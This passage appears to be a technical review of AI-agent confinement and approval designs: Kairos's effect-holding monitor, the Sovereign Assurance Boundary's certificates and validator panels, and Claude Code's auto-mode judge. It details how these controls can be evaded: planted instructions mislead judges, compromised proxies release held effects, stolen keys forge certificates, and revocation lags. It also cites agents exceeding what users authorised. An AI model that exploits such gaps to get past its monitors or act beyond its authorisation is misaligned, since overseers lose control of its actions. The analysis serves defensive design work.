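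This policy is well suited to AgentDojo's attacks, because a planted instruction usually introduces an address or recipient that no trusted source has mentioned. On AutoDojo, a harder benchmark that lets the attacker rewrite each instruction over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

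On the open-ended tasks of a third benchmark, AgentDyn, only 1.7% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent. Later steps often needed something the monitor was still holding.

These results are evidence about the policy and the judge, but provide almost no evidence about confinement. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers fed Kairos tool calls through an adapter instead of real file operations and requests. They also ran each configuration only once. They timed the real boundary separately and found it added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each request, far less than the time an agent spends waiting for its model. Calls to the judge increased token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs.

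### What Kairos assumes about the host

Confinement holds only if the host, the isolation layer and the monitor work correctly and the attacker cannot compromise them. Hempel and colleagues assume all of this, and also that the monitor is small enough to validate. The prototype's monitor relies on a general-purpose web proxy and a file service, which both process data from an agent that may be hostile. An agent that broke into either one on the host could release its own held effects. Running the monitor in a confidential virtual machine, as Airlock does with its supervisor, would protect it from the host but not from flaws in the proxy.

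Kairos also leaves the agent's credentials inside the microVM, whereas OpenShell's supervisor replaces them with fake ones. The monitor can detect a known secret on its way out, but not if the agent has disguised it. An operator could combine the two approaches so that the microVM holds no real credentials.

### Certificates for changes to infrastructure

A monitor can hold a file write in a spare layer, but a change to a live payment service takes effect at once. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), a June preprint from OpenKedge.io, therefore collects every judgement before anything happens. If the coding agent wants to deploy its repaired payment library, the request goes through these steps:

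1. The agent, which has no production credentials, submits a proposal. A compiler turns it into a contract that names the change, the target and a way to reverse it.
2. A collector gathers evidence, such as test results and build records, and computes its hash.
3. A scorer rates the possible consequences. Depending on the rating, the policy engine requires only a rule check, a panel of validators, or a panel and human approval.
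4. Each validator reviews the contract and evidence, then signs its vote together with the contract and the evidence hash. Validators can be language models, and they hold no credentials for the target.
5. A trusted admission service uses the policy engine to check the signatures, the number of votes and any vetoes. If everything is in order, it signs a certificate. He and Yu call this service an "assurance airlock", but it has no connection with the Airlock system.
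6. A broker, the only component that can change production, verifies the certificate and checks that the target has not changed too much since the collector gathered the evidence. It makes the change and signs a record of the outcome.

The TCB contains the admission service, the policy engine, the broker, the revocation controller, the signing keys and the ledger that stores certificates and outcomes. The validators are outside it. A signature proves which validator cast a vote, but the admission service doesn't rely on the vote being right.

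He and Yu also leave out the scorer, which is harder to justify. If it rates a dangerous deployment as minor, no validator or person reviews the change, and every trusted component still does its job correctly. The scorer therefore belongs to the TCB for any policy that requires approval of dangerous changes. It adds up five weighted ratings:

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B is the number of systems affected, P the extra privileges needed, D the sensitivity of the data, I the difficulty of undoing the change and U the uncertainty of the evidence. With equal weights, deleting the only backup could get the highest rating for I and still score only a fifth of the maximum if the other ratings were zero. A companion preprint, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), avoids this problem by basing the score mainly on the largest single risk.

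### How reliable a panel of models is

The companion preprint tests panels of validators on 500 proposed infrastructure changes. A single validator approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while a panel approved 0.3%. These rates exclude ambiguous proposals, where judgement matters most.

Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much a panel can improve on a single validator. Suppose three validators each approve 18.5% of unsafe changes, and two votes are enough for approval. The panel would approve 9.0% of unsafe changes if their errors were independent, but 18.5%, the same as one validator, if they always erred together. He and Yu therefore choose validators from different model families, measure how often they fail together and give certain specialist validators a veto. They also warn that instructions planted in the contract or the evidence could mislead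 validators.

The test of the full system used 500 labelled contracts, run five times on one workstation with simulated cloud services:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time for admission by rules alone | 1.84 milliseconds |
| Median time for admission with three validators | 185 milliseconds |
| Median time for the broker's checks | 0.15 milliseconds |
| Unsafe admission rate | 0.4% |
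| Agreement with human experts on which checks a change needs | 96.8% |

The last row concerns the scorer, which disagreed with the experts on about 16 of the 500 contracts, and He and Yu do not report how many of those received too little checking. The time given for admission with validators may be too low, since panels in the companion preprint took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds.

### Keys, policy versions and late revocations

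Someone who steals a validator's key can cast one false vote, but someone who steals the admission service's key can forge whole certificates that the broker will accept. Anyone who can use the broker's own access to production needs no certificate. He and Yu count the signing keys as trusted and provide for replacing them, but they do not say where to store them or who may use them. A hardware module could stop an attacker from copying the admission service's key, but an attacker who controls the service could still have the module sign a false certificate.

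Narrow credentials reduce the damage on the broker's side. *OpenKedge* (2026), which the Sovereign Assurance Boundary builds on, carries out each change under a short-lived identity that covers only the approved action.

Every certificate names a policy version, a validity period and a revocation epoch, which is a number that the revocation controller raises when it withdraws authority. The broker acts only if the version and epoch are current and the period has not ended. If the operator tightens the policy while a deployment is waiting, the broker rejects the old certificate and the agent has to apply again.

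A revocation takes effect only when it reaches the broker. On the test workstation, 95% of updates arrived within 12.4 milliseconds, but they would take longer to reach brokers in distant data centres. Brokers may also cache the revocation state for a limited time. With a 30-second limit, a broker could act on a revoked certificate for up to 30 seconds, or slightly longer if the update was already late when the broker fetched its copy.

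A broker that can't obtain fresh revocation state refuses changes that have serious consequences, but this fail-closed rule doesn't cover small, reversible changes. The rule is safer than OpenShell's earlier design, which kept the old grants until contact returned. The preprint doesn't explain how the revocation controller recovers its epoch after a restart, so a rollback could revive revoked certificates that had not yet expired.

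### A crash between the decision and its record

The two systems have to preserve different things through a restart:

| State | Kairos | Sovereign Assurance Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a decision | Held file changes and requests, in order, and the stand-in replies that the agent received | Contracts and the evidence for them |
| Decided | The judge's decisions, and which effects the monitor has released | Certificates with their signed votes, and which of them the broker has used |
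| Withdrawn | Refused effects | The revocation epoch, suspensions and the policy version |
| Needed for a later review | The record of effects and where their values came from | Outcome records and the full evidence, because a certificate contains only its hash |

The order matters in Kairos because later effects may build on earlier ones. He and Yu do not describe any record of certificate use, and none of the broker's listed checks prevents it from using a certificate twice within its validity period.

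If Kairos's monitor crashes while still holding effects, nothing has left the sandbox, though the agent may treat a message as sent. A crash during a release is more serious, because the monitor may have copied half of the file changes into the real directory or sent a request without recording it. The write-ahead log contains the earlier versions of the files, but Hempel and colleagues describe it as a way to discard held work and give no procedure for recovering from a crash.

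The broker has a similar gap. It may deploy the payment library and crash before it records the outcome. After the restart, the ledger contains a certificate without an outcome, as it would if the broker had never begun the deployment. He and Yu list a failed ledger write as a possible fault but do not say what the broker should do next.

A better log on the broker's side can't resolve this. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) cites a machine-checked result that the sender's records alone cannot safely distinguish a write that never arrived from one that succeeded. *Nexus* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent was stopped just after an outside service had stored the third of six steps and before the agent had recorded it. Over 24 runs with four recovery methods, the service stored 174 effects when 144 were needed. Every run still reached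 the right result, but continuing without duplicates depended on the service recognising repeated requests.

Other designs at least make the uncertainty visible. The agent program in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) logs each call with side effects before the tool starts, and after a crash it marks unfinished calls as having an unknown outcome. It does not force these entries to disk, so a power failure could still erase them. *Cordon* (2026) saves a list of all staged changes and pending effects before it commits them, and it resends an effect only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. The broker could similarly record its intention before it acts and send the certificate's hash with the request, so that the target can reject a repeat. But *Atomix* (2026), which also delays agents' effects until it is safe to make them permanent, does not claim full crash-safe, exactly-once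 execution.

### How much harm a misled judge can authorise

A judge outside the TCB can still approve something harmful. If the setup guide persuades Kairos's judge that the hook is legitimate, the monitor installs the hook, but all three confinement guarantees still hold. The judge is therefore outside the TCB for the policy that nothing leaves without the monitor's release, but inside it for a policy against installing malicious code.

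Both preprints respond by limiting the judge's authority. The judge decides only what the rules leave open, and it can't act by itself. The protection this gives depends on what the rules refuse outright. The Kairos benchmarks had no rules that refused actions, because the researchers didn't want to build their knowledge of the attacks into the policy. In that configuration, a judge that approved everything would have left the agent undefended, because it would have released every effect that the policy didn't. The Sovereign Assurance Boundary has a category of prohibited actions, such as deleting audit logs, that no number of votes can approve.

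Operators can also limit what the judge reads. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model approves or blocks the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this judge receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not tool output or the agent's explanations. Text planted in a web page therefore can't reach the judge directly. But the judge may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it, which is the kind of information Kairos supplies. In Anthropic's tests, the judge missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

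Replacing the model with a person doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 hired testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the model blocked 89%. They weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

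The limits on a judge also have to cover what the things it approves can do later. A rule against sending keys out would stop the approved hook from stealing a key inside Kairos's microVM, but by then the monitor has copied the hook into the user's real directory. If the user later makes a commit there outside the sandbox, the hook runs with the user's own rights and the monitor can't intervene. To exclude that risk, an operator has to refuse all hook files, which means the agent can't complete a setup that needs one.
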